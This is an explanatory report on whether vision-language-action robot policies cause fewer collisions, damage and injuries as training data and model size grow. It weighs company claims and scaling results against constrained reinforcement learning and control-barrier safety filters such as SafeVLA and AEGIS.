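# Whether generalist robot policies act less unsafely as their data and models grow

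## What is claimed, and how safety and scale are measured

A generalist robot policy is a single learned model that performs many tasks by turning camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into motion. With conventional factory robots, engineers program each motion in advance and usually keep people out with a cage. Companies that build robots on learned policies often say that their machines will act more safely as training data and models grow. This expectation comes from language models. In 2020, the writer Gwern argued that recent advances in AI came from bigger models, bigger datasets and more computation, a view he named the scaling hypothesis (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The hypothesis is about capability, so extending it to safety is a further step.

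If growth alone makes a policy safe enough, a robot maker can invest in data and computing and expect safety to follow. Otherwise, the maker has to add training aimed explicitly at avoiding harm, or a safety layer, which is a separate component that checks, alters or blocks the policy's actions.

### How a vision-language-action model is trained and run

These policies are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start from a network already trained on images and text, called the backbone, and add robot actions as its output. They start from a backbone because robot data is scarce. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites an estimate that the largest datasets from remotely operated robots contain about a year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view what a vision-language model trains on.

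Demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task done properly, come next. In the most common arrangement, as Potter describes it, a person uses controls connected directly to the robot to steer it through folding a shirt or pouring water, while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the commands. Collecting demonstrations is slow. DROID, a well-known dataset of 76,000 recordings, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to gather.

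Training then consists of imitation. The model receives the images and robot state from one moment of a demonstration and predicts what the robot did next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, give a typical modern version. They leave the backbone as it is and train only a second network, the action head. They take a short run of recorded commands $A$ (a "chunk"), blend it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

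$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A,$$

and train the head to output $A - \epsilon$, the direction that leads from the noise back to what the operator did. The penalty is the squared error in that direction, averaged over the robot's degrees of freedom and the time steps. Nothing in the average depends on what the arm would have hit. An error of two centimetres costs the same over an empty table as it does beside somebody's wrist.

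For each chunk of commands, the backbone processes the latest images and the instruction once. The action head then refines fresh noise into the chunk in four steps, and the robot carries out the commands in order. In one of the simulated tests, a chunk holds 16 commands, and the robot executes eight of them before the policy takes in new images. The robot therefore always acts on slightly old images. On a real two-armed robot, the median time from observation to new chunk was 384 milliseconds with a backbone of 552 billion parameters and 311 milliseconds with one of 2 billion.

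### What "scale" lumps together

For language models, researchers have a standard formula for how prediction error $L$ on unseen data falls with size. *Physical AI* gives it in this form:

$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of model parameters (model scale), $D$ is the amount of training data (data scale), and $L_{\text{floor}}$ is the error that remains however large either becomes. Training computation is roughly $6ND$, so it rises when either increases. The error formula has no term for the variety of the data, so it treats every unit of data as equally informative. This fits robot recordings poorly, because many are near-copies of one another.

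Companies most readily quote hours of data, and more hours do seem to improve performance. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on later tasks kept rising as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real robot operation, with no sign of levelling off. The robotics company Generalist AI has described on its blog, without peer review, a model pretrained on more than 270,000 hours. It reported that prediction error fell steadily with more data for models of seven billion parameters and up, while models of about one billion stopped improving, so the benefit of extra data depended on model size.

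Adding variety to the training data has a different effect from adding hours. *Physical AI* reviews a study of single tasks in which success in new places rose with the number of environments and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in environments already covered stopped helping beyond a certain point. But adding more kinds of data does not always help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, pretrained the same model on progressively broader mixtures and tested it on simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded 45.1% of the time with no robot pretraining and 54.7% with a standard public collection of robot data. Adding real recordings from other kinds of robot lowered success to 48.8%, and the broadest mixture reached only 50.0%. Training length seems to have been the same for every mixture. If so, the model had less practice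 on each source in the broader mixtures, which may explain part of the drop. On a real arm, with operators who did not know which version they were running, every pretrained version beat the one without pretraining, though adding simulated data hurt on several tasks. A company's announcement of "ten times more data" is therefore not very informative unless the company also says what kind of data it added.

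The effect of parameter count is hard to isolate. Each model generation, meaning a successive release of a policy, usually changes data, size, training method and hardware together, and newer models aren't always larger. In the lineage that *Recurrent-Depth VLA* (2026) traces, RT-2 replaced training from scratch with a pretrained model of 55 billion parameters, and the later π0 changed how actions are produced. Nvidia's much more recent GR00T N1.7 uses a backbone of 2 billion parameters. If a new release breaks fewer plates than the old one, the cause could be more demonstrations, a larger network, a better camera, a softer gripper or a move to an easier kitchen.

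*ScaleVLA* comes closer to a controlled test of scale than any comparison of released models. It kept the demonstrations, action head and training budget fixed while swapping backbones from 2 to 552 billion parameters. The largest backbone did best on average in every simulated benchmark, but it also came from a different model family, gave the action head 568 tokens of input per observation instead of 212, and ran on four processors instead of one. The 552 billion figure also overstates the computation it performs, because it activates only a fraction of its parameters at a time and half of its layers never run in this set-up. Within one family of smaller backbones, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters lowered success under altered test conditions from 29.3% to 22.8%.

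In the same paper, a real robot had to plug in a phone charger, and each policy made 25 attempts. The policy with the 2-billion-parameter backbone triggered several safety stops because the arm had too little clearance, while the one with the largest backbone triggered none. Safety stops are the right kind of event to count, and this difference is in the direction the companies would predict, but 25 attempts are few and the backbones differed in more than size.

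### Unsafe actions and their grades

An unsafe action is a robot motion that injures a person, damages something, or breaches a stated safety limit. This report grades unsafe actions as contact, damage or injury. Contact counts as unsafe when it breaches a stated limit, which can be as strict as "touch nobody". A limit is needed because manipulation requires contact, and a robot cannot plug in a charger without pushing. Damage means that something breaks, spills or needs repair. Injury means bodily harm to a person. The same motion can fall into any of these grades. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says that severity depends on the shape of the contact, the part of the body, and whether the person can recoil, as well as the size, speed and duration of the load.

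Industrial robotics has fairly detailed rules for this, currently set out in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The second edition of Part 2, ISO 10218-2:2025, replaces the 2011 edition and incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that an annex gives force and pressure limits for two situations: the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away, or it merely pushes the body part aside. Force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges.

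The numbers rest on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them largely to a project at the University of Mainz that measured where pain begins in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. For impacts shorter than half a second, the permitted values are at least twice those for clamping. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. If the moving part of the robot has effective mass $m_R$, the struck body part $m_H$, and the tissue stiffness $k$, then the energy that goes into the tissue at impact speed $v$ must stay below what the tissue can store at the maximum force:

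$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 \;\le\; \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

In this model, doubling the speed doubles the peak force. Once the robot is much heavier than the body part, extra robot mass hardly changes the peak force, which leaves speed as the variable to control. A policy also sets the speed with every chunk of actions.

The same standard also has a simpler limit, which applies directly to speed. IBF Solutions lists "reduced speed" among the mandatory safety functions, and when it is active the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm moves nearly 10 centimetres during the 384-millisecond round trip of the largest *ScaleVLA* policy and about 8 centimetres during the smallest policy's round trip. Anyone with a suitable sensor can check limits like these, and ISO has published *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) on how to measure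 contact forces and pressures.

These limits have two drawbacks as a yardstick for generalist robots. First, ISO's page for the standard (2025) excludes places where the public or non-working adults have access, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists household consumer products among the exclusions from Part 1. The limits can still be applied to a household robot, but pain thresholds from healthy adults may be too high for a toddler. Second, ISO does not recognise a "collaborative robot", only a collaborative application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task. ISO's example contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A policy that moves both in the same way is not equally safe with both, so a claim that a policy is safe is incomplete unless it specifies the application.

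### From counts to rates

A count of unsafe actions means little without exposure, the amount of operation over which they occurred. The harm rate is unsafe actions divided by exposure. With $U$ unsafe actions of a given grade in $n$ attempted tasks over $T$ hours,

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{U}{n}, \qquad r_{\text{hour}} = \frac{U}{T} = r_{\text{task}} \times \frac{n}{T}.$$

Unsafe actions per task and per hour can move in opposite directions, because better policies are often faster. In the charger experiment, successful attempts under familiar conditions took a median of 147.1 seconds with the smallest backbone and 114.4 with the largest. At those speeds, a robot working without a break would complete about 24 and 31 tasks an hour, respectively. The faster policy would need 22% fewer unsafe actions per task just to match the slower one's hourly rate. The hourly rate is also flawed because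 it favors robots that do less. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot that stays switched off trivially meets the safety limits.

Supervision complicates both rates. When a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot (an intervention), the log may show no harm even though the policy would have caused some on its own. Task success rate, which most of the scaling studies above report, cannot replace either rate because it counts attempts that reach the goal regardless of what happened along the way.

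### Three strengths of the claim

"Scaling makes robots safer" can mean at least three things, and a developer may have evidence for one but not the others.

- **(a) The weak claim:** unsafe actions per task fall as data or models grow, other things being equal.
- **(b) The practical claim:** they fall fast enough to matter in use, at the speeds, in the places and in the numbers in which people will run the robots.
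- **(c) The sufficiency claim:** they fall so far that the robot needs no explicit safety training and no safety layer.

Claim (a) can be true while (b) is still far from true. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in data halved the rate of unsafe actions per task. Claim (a) would then be true, but a hundredfold reduction would take more than four million times the data. Starting from the 270,000 hours that Generalist AI reports, that is over a trillion hours. Wider deployment can also increase the total number of unsafe actions. If the hourly rate halves while robot-hours grow tenfold, five times as many unsafe actions occur.

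A possible floor on harm separates (b) from (c). If harm follows a curve like the one for prediction error, some of it may remain however large $N$ and $D$ become. Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends on its severity grade, since a household might accept a scuffed cupboard door every month but would hardly accept a crushed finger every year.

Claim (a) gives the maker a reason to keep scaling, but not to leave out any protections. Claim (b) would justify relying on scale for much of the improvement while keeping the robot's existing protections. Only claim (c) would justify removing them, and it conflicts with established practice in factories, where the 2025 standard requires an emergency stop and a protective stop however well the robot's controller performs.

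## The case that more data and larger models make robots safer

The argument that scale makes robots safer is scattered across interviews, product pages and research announcements, where companies say much more about reliability than about harm.

### What the companies claim

Brett Adcock, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker Figure, says safety is his main concern about putting robots in homes, according to Lobstercast's *The Humanoid Takeover* (2026), a summary of his remarks. He distinguishes semantic safety, which means understanding that a lit candle or a pot of boiling water is dangerous to knock over, from intrinsic safety, which means having a body that can be safe around people and pets. He believes Figure can build intrinsically safe robots, potentially safer than humans. The company plans to expand from one home to ten, then a hundred, and eventually ten million. Adcock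 will consider the robot ready when he can leave it unsupervised with his children.

The progress he cites, though, is in reliability. According to Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, Figure's first robot ran for about an hour before a fault and its second had roughly one fault a day, while faults across the fleet of its third now come weekly rather than daily. Faults are a loose guide to unsafe actions, since a robot can freeze without doing any harm, or crack a plate and still finish its task. Each generation also brought new hardware, so nobody can credit the trend to data or model size alone. Adcock adds that the total number of faults is rising as the fleet grows.

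Figure has also promised safety work outside the policy. heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* describes plans to test the robots' stability, their recognition of people and animals, and their evasive movements. A former engineer has sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* quotes a conference panellist who said that Tesla's Optimus humanoid had no easy stop and that this breached the safety standard. Her remark predates Figure's plan and does not show what Tesla itself claims.

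1X designs its NEO humanoid for homes. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, argued in an NVIDIA podcast that robots must live and learn among people to become careful around people and pets, which is a simple form of the argument that scale improves safety. 1X also builds safety into the robot's body. Its product page lists a soft polymer covering, a low-energy tendon drive and joints that fingers cannot get into, all of which work equally well whether the policy is good or bad.

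Skild AI, which builds one model for many kinds of robot, similarly promises a separate safeguard. According to The Truth International, the company claims that built-in power limits stop robots from applying dangerous force. In its own posts, such as *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), the company emphasises generality across tasks and hardware.

Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence mostly claim that their models are capable and reliable. When Generalist announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026, it defined its goal, "mastery", as reliability, speed and improvisation. It came closest to a safety claim when it wrote that physical experience lets a robot "recover from the unexpected (before it gets much worse)". But it conceded that improvised behaviour, such as reaching for a falling object, can be a liability, and said it would work on steering its models towards what users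 want. Physical Intelligence describes its models by their success rate, throughput and generalisation to new places.

### The argument at its strongest

More data and larger models could plausibly make robots safer in several ways. A policy that better predicts what a competent person would do next makes fewer wrong motions, and many accidents begin with a wrong motion. With more varied data, the policy encounters fewer situations for which it has no relevant training. Pretraining on text, images and video teaches it facts that would be dangerous to learn by trial and error in a home, such as that glass breaks and boiling water burns. Once robots are in use, developers can also train on real failures that nobody staged.

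Hand-written safety rules only cover situations that somebody anticipated. Adcock doubts that anyone can anticipate enough of them for a humanoid, which can be in far more states than a car on a road. "You can't reasonably predict what the robot's gonna look like" at every moment, he told Sourcery. If he is right, a learned policy with broad experience might handle a strange situation sensibly where a hand-written rule would be missing or wrong.

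### Prediction error and the GEN-0 result

The best-supported claim is that prediction error falls with scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) varied model size (one, six and seven billion parameters) and the amount of pretraining data, using subsets of the 270,000 hours mentioned earlier. The main measure was prediction error on recordings held back from training.

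After pretraining, Generalist trained the models further on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Models with more pretraining data had lower prediction error on all 16. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining data also raised the average success rate, even when the models had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining set with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. However, Generalist did not count collisions, damage or excessive forces.

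For a fixed amount of later training, Generalist fits the error $L$ on a task with a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of recorded action trajectories in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the task. The exponent $\alpha_D$ determines how quickly error falls as data grows. Generalist's text gives no value for it. If it were 0.2, for illustration, doubling the data would multiply the error by $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$, a cut of 13%, and halving the error would take $2^{1/0.2} = 32$ times as much data. If recordings keep the same average length, 270,000 hours would have to grow to about 8.6 million. At the 10,000 new hours a week that Generalist reported, collecting the difference would take about 16 years. With an exponent of 0.4, it would take less than two and a half years. Generalist says its collection is accelerating,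 which would shorten both times, but the law's practical value still depends on $\alpha_D$, which differs from task to task.

Unlike the formula for language models, this one has no minimum error, so taken literally it implies that enough data would drive the error to zero. That can't be quite right for human recordings, because two careful people will pour the same glass of water differently and no model can predict both exactly. A power law may still fit well over the range that Generalist tested, but it is much less reliable at the very low error rates that would justify doing without a safety layer.

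Generalist's later results also reflect changes other than scale. By the time of GEN-1, its dataset had somewhat less than doubled, to over half a million hours. With the illustrative exponent of 0.2, that growth alone would cut prediction error by about 12%. The company credits GEN-1's much higher success rates to algorithmic advances as well as more data and computing, and describes GEN-1 as a system with many components besides the trained model.

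### When more robot data makes a policy worse

The company Generalist concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from outside suppliers and compared them on ten long sets of tasks. For one supplier, a dataset combining two kinds of recording led to about 3% more prediction error on dexterous tasks than either kind alone. The combined data did better on a second measure, of how well the range of motions a model proposes fits the recorded motions, and Generalist thinks models that score well on it may benefit more from later training by trial and error. The differences are small, but even with carefully collected data, adding more did not always lower the error.

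Wang and colleagues found larger losses when they pooled data from different robots. Their results in LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, resembled the kitchen results described earlier. With five demonstrations per task and the pretrained backbone frozen, the policy succeeded 66.9% of the time without robot pretraining and 77.3% after pretraining on the standard public collection. Adding real recordings from other robots lowered success to 73.8%, and adding simulated recordings lowered it further to 72.1%. Success rose to 75.1% when they added recordings that describe motion by joint angles. The pattern was similar, though weaker, when they trained the backbone too. In the kitchen benchmark, success fell most on opening and closing doors and drawers, from 72.3% with the public data to 56.7%, before partly recovering.

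Training a model on one thing can make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Robots differ in their joints, cameras and control rates, so the same recorded numbers can stand for different movements. Part of the problem is how the data describes motion. When Wang and colleagues expressed each movement relative to the robot's gripper, pretraining on the full mixture with a trainable backbone raised the success rate on the LIBERO benchmark by 2.6 percentage points. Pretraining lowered it by 0.9 points when they expressed the same movements relative to the fixed surroundings.

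Advocates of scale can reply that every mixture still beat training from scratch, on average, in both benchmarks. They could also say that the experiment was too small. Wang and colleagues used a backbone of about two billion parameters and an action network of 0.7 billion, which puts their policy between the GEN-0 model that stopped improving and the larger ones that kept improving. Their training was also short for the amount of data. At 256 samples a step for 240,000 steps, the model drew about 61 million samples, so it saw at most about a third of the broadest mixture, which contained around 180 million. A larger model with more training might well have handled the variety.

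Generalist avoids the difficulties of training on several robots by leaving robots out of pretraining altogether. For GEN-0 and GEN-1, it trained the base model on recordings from low-cost devices worn by people, and GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Skild AI instead favours training on many more robots. In *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), it argues that a controller trained for one robot memorises a strategy for that body and fails when something unexpected happens.

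These replies are plausible, but they conflict, and Wang and colleagues tested only one model size, so their study cannot show whether a larger model would remove the problem. The study does count against the crudest version of the scale argument, because a company that adds recordings from whatever robots it can find cannot assume that its task success will rise, let alone its safety. Lower success does not necessarily mean more harm, however. A policy that fails to open a drawer may have pulled too hard, or it may have missed the handle and touched nothing.

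### Helix 02 and the step from errors to accidents

Figure relies on learned control more than most. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controller made of three networks. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction and passes on a goal, such as walking to the dishwasher. System 1 turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

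System 0, which has only 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to track more than 1,000 hours of human movement, using over 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions so that the result would carry over to real robots. Figure says it made the change because conventional systems use separate controllers for walking and handling objects, and the hand-offs between them are slow and brittle. In a four-minute demonstration, the new system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions, closing a drawer with the robot's hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot.

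Figure writes that System 0 ensures every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", but it gives no failure rate. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on errors or the number of attempts behind the footage, and that the dishes were plastic. System 0 can also provide only a limited kind of safety, because it receives joint readings and the motion of the robot's base but no camera images. It can help keep the robot from falling on a toddler, but it cannot detect the toddler, so avoiding the toddler depends on the networks above it. A robot that uses its hip and feet as tools also has more surfaces that could press against someone.

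Helix 02 therefore shows learning displacing engineered control, but it is weak evidence that scale was responsible. The network that replaced the code is tiny by the standards of this field, and Figure also changed the training method and the hardware. Engineers can inspect hand-written code line by line, which is harder to do with a network. But 109,504 lines can contain many mistakes, and a rule that works in each part may still fail when the parts interact. Comparing accidents under the old and new controllers would show which matters more, but Figure's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

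Long tasks strengthen the scale argument because small improvements in each action add up. If each of the 61 actions succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes the whole sequence in $0.99^{61} \approx 54\%$ of attempts. At 99.9% per action, it completes 94%. Cutting each action's failure rate tenfold therefore reduces failed runs from 46% to 6%, and the robot has fewer chances to drop a plate or stumble into somebody. If a constant share of failed runs ends in harm, the harm from failures falls in the same proportion.

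That constant share is an inference, because Generalist measured error and success and Figure counts faults, but neither tracks how many failures hurt someone or break something. A low error rate in one condition also may not hold in another. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations from a scripted expert that inserted a parcel into a container in simulation. At normal speed, the expert and the policy each succeeded in all 100 attempts. At double speed, which the demonstrations also covered, the expert succeeded in 84 and the policy in 53. Most of the policy's failures were misaligned insertions. The comparison was not entirely even, because the script had direct access to the simulator's state, and the researchers did not vary scale. Still, a developer who tested only at normal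 speed would have judged the two equal. Companies are under commercial pressure to make robots faster, and GEN-1 works at up to about three times the speed of earlier systems, so a company may measure errors under different conditions from those in which its customers run the robot.

### Rare situations, outside knowledge and deployed fleets

As noted earlier, success in unfamiliar places rises with the number of environments in the training data, so part of the claim about variety has been measured. Generalist adds examples of recovery from mishaps. When a washer slipped, a robot running GEN-1 might set it down and grasp it again, wedge it partly into its slot to turn it, or bring in the other hand. The company describes these behaviours as well outside the training distribution. They make it plausible that broad experience helps with surprises, though a recovery that works for a washer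 could be the wrong response to a slipping kitchen knife. They are also selected cases, and Generalist doesn't report how often improvisations go well or badly.

Companies look partly to the web to teach robots about fragile and dangerous things. 1X says that NEO learns from internet-scale video, is then fine-tuned on robot data, and can handle objects and places it has never encountered, according to AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*. Physical Intelligence describes research in which models become able to transfer what they learn from videos of people to robot tasks as they grow. Both claims are about capability. They support Adcock's semantic safety only if a policy that has learned facts about candles and boiling water also moves differently near them. Generalist gives less weight to web data. It trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings and expects what it calls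 "physical commonsense" to come from physical experience, so leading advocates of scale disagree about where a robot's caution should come from.

Pretraining matters even more for the newest models because they can learn a task from so little demonstration. Generalist says that GEN-1.5 needs as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, and Skild claims that its S1 model needs only a single video (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). A 12-second demonstration of wiping a table contains almost nothing about what to do when a child reaches across it, so the robot's response has to come from its earlier training or from a separate safeguard.

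Some companies expect deployed robots to supply the experience that recordings lack. TBPN Digest's *1x technologies ceo on deploying 100 neo humanoid robots into homes* (2025) describes 1X's plan to put robots into homes when they succeed at perhaps half their tasks, then train on both the successes and the corrected failures. The company prefers homes because, it says, factories yield nothing new after 20 to 30 hours of useful data. Skild likewise says it refines its model with data from every robot that runs the model. But, as NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes, robots without enough data to work reliably can't be deployed widely enough to collect more.

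1X's soft covering and low-energy drive offer a way around this, because they are meant to make failures tolerable while the policy is still poor. Adcock likewise has people monitor the robots in his own home. In both cases, protection that does not come from scale has to be in place before a larger fleet can improve the policy. The companies' accounts of this loop also include no measurements showing that harm falls as a fleet grows. A fleet's data will include many minor failures, and it seems reasonable to expect a policy to improve on those. Serious injuries should be rare, and they become rarer as the robots get better. If one task in a million ends with a crushed finger, a million tasks yield a single example to learn from, and only after someone has been hurt.

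## The case for adding safety explicitly, in training or in a separate layer

Many researchers and engineers doubt that a policy trained only to imitate people or finish tasks will become safe enough as a by-product. They do not object to more data or larger models, but they do not want to wait for a growing fleet to cause injuries that can be used as training data. Some make avoiding harm an explicit training objective, so that the policy learns caution along with the task. Others add a safety layer whose behaviour they can check without knowing what the policy has learned.

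### Training under a limit on harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. If only finishing earns reward, a robot that knocks over a vase on its way scores the same as one that goes around it. Developers can subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but they have to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the policy still causes collisions when that helps it finish, and if it is too large, the policy learns to do very little.

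Constrained learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, look for the policy parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ is the expected safety cost of a run, and $b$ is the highest expected cost the developer will tolerate. Training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. To find the penalty that meets the limit, it raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $b$ and lowers it while the cost is below. Training language models to refuse harmful requests has a similar aim, but a robot can also carry out a harmless request dangerously.

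Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their policies in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors, using 150,000 generated scenes. The robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both in turn. The scenes contained tight corners, obstacles that had left the camera's view, fragile things close to the target, precariously balanced objects and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. A violation visible in a single moment, such as touching a lit stove, counted once for every time step it lasted. A violation visible only over a sequence of steps, such as knocking over a precariously balanced object, counted once in total.

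The starting point was SPOC, a policy trained by imitation. The main baseline was FLaRe, the previous best method, which improves such a policy with reinforcement learning aimed only at task success. The table lists each policy's success rate and then its average safety cost per run.

| Task | SPOC (imitation only) | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
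| Pick up an object | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it, then pick it up | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA had an 83.58% lower cumulative safety cost than FLaRe and a 3.85% higher success rate. The first figure matches the drop in total cost across the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the longest task. The second is a relative gain, equal to about three percentage points.

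On the longest task, the change from SPOC to FLaRe, which was trained for success alone, made the robot succeed more than four times as often and tripled its safety cost. Part of that increase may occur because the robot gets further and so has more chances to hit things, but the people in the house would still experience the extra collisions. In an example on the *SafeVLA* project page, a baseline policy fetching a bowl pushes a cooler along the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly rams a drawer with its arm before completing the task.

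A fixed penalty did worse than the limit. When Zhang and colleagues added one to FLaRe, its cost on the finding task fell to 4.8, but success fell to 75%, and its cost on the picking-up task did not fall. The training scenes also mattered. A version of SafeVLA trained with the same limit, but in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, had a cost of 5.0 on the finding task instead of 1.9. An explicit objective therefore helps little if training seldom includes the hazards, which partly supports the case for more varied data.

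These results have several limits. Zhang and colleagues set the limit $b$ at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so it reflects how an earlier method performed, not what a household would tolerate. The cost also ignores severity, since a step spent scraping against a wall counts the same as a step spent dragging a pitchfork. Under distribution shift, the policy became less safe. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, its cost for picking things up rose from 0.37 to 1.82, although that was still well below FLaRe's cost in familiar scenes. They also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot, but they provide only videos of it, without collision counts. Because they compared training objectives and not model sizes, they cannot rule out that a much larger policy would have learned to act safely without the limit.

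Another weakness of a limit on expected cost is that it constrains only the average. A limit of two units per run allows two brief bumps in every run, or 200 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. SafeVLA's worst run had about a thirty-fifth of the cost of FLaRe's, but the constraint did not require this. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such methods for leaving some violations in place or making the policy too timid. It instead learns which situations the robot can still get out of safely, then trains the policy by rewarding task progress inside that region and recovery near its edge. Across five simulated benchmarks, this lowered safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised success by 13 percentage points.

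Reinforcement learning also needs failures to learn from, and causing them in a real kitchen could be dangerous. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to let the policy fail in predicted scenarios instead. A video model predicts what the cameras would see after each proposed action, and a small network estimates the chance of contact. For each group of tasks, the developers trained both models on 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. The policy then practised using the models' predictions.

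### A barrier function, step by step

All of these methods leave the final decision to a learned policy. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, object that the robot's safety then depends on how well the policy generalises. They prefer to use a control barrier function to check every action just before the robot carries it out.

Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle beyond the required margin. If the margin is 5 centimetres and the gripper is 15 centimetres from a vase, then $h = 0.10$ metres. At each step $k$, the filter takes the policy's action $u_{\text{policy}}$ and finds the closest action $u$ that keeps the robot from approaching too quickly:

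$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that the robot may cover in one step. With $h = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the next value of $h$ must be at least 0.08 metres, so the gripper may move at most 2 centimetres closer. If the policy commands a motion of 5 centimetres straight towards the vase, the filter cuts it to 2. The filter doesn't change a motion of 1 centimetre, or any motion away from the vase. If the gripper keeps approaching as fast as permitted, the minimum falls to 0.064 and then 0.051 metres over the next two steps, and about 1.1 centimetres remain after ten steps in total. Each step leaves at least 80% of the remaining distance, so the gripper never reaches the margin, whatever motion the policy commands.

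This argument holds however good or bad the policy is, which is its main attraction. But the filter does not limit how hard the robot hits something if the distance estimate is wrong. At 20 steps a second, 2 centimetres per step is 400 millimetres per second, well above the industrial reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second. With these settings, the filter becomes stricter than that limit only in about the last 6 centimetres before the margin.

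A moving person is harder to protect than a stationary vase. Suppose a hand approaches the gripper at 1 metre per second. In one step, a twentieth of a second, it uses up 5 centimetres of the 10-centimetre margin. The rule allows a loss of only 2, so the robot has to back away 3 centimetres in that step. If the arm cannot do that, no available action satisfies the constraint, and the guarantee fails.

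### What filters achieve with a real policy

Hu and colleagues built a filter of this kind, AEGIS, and added it to π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, without retraining the policy. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras locate it in space, and the program encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids. The filter then adjusts the policy's commands to keep the ellipsoids apart. This adjustment takes about a third of a millisecond to calculate. The constraint is less conservative than the one worked out above, with settings equivalent to a $\gamma$ of about 0.5.

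AEGIS, a safety filter, reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 16 tabletop tasks with household objects placed near the target or in the robot's path. In 1,600 runs with full control over the gripper's position and orientation, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the filter, at least four runs in ten completed the task despite a collision. Success improved partly because collisions can spoil tasks, for example when an obstacle falls over and hides the object the robot needs.

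The filter did not always improve safety and success together. On the longest tasks, it raised the share of collision-free runs from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. It sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then behaved erratically.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not collide, but 31.1% of runs still contained a collision. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the obstacle, or the program discarded too many of the points that showed its shape. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things.

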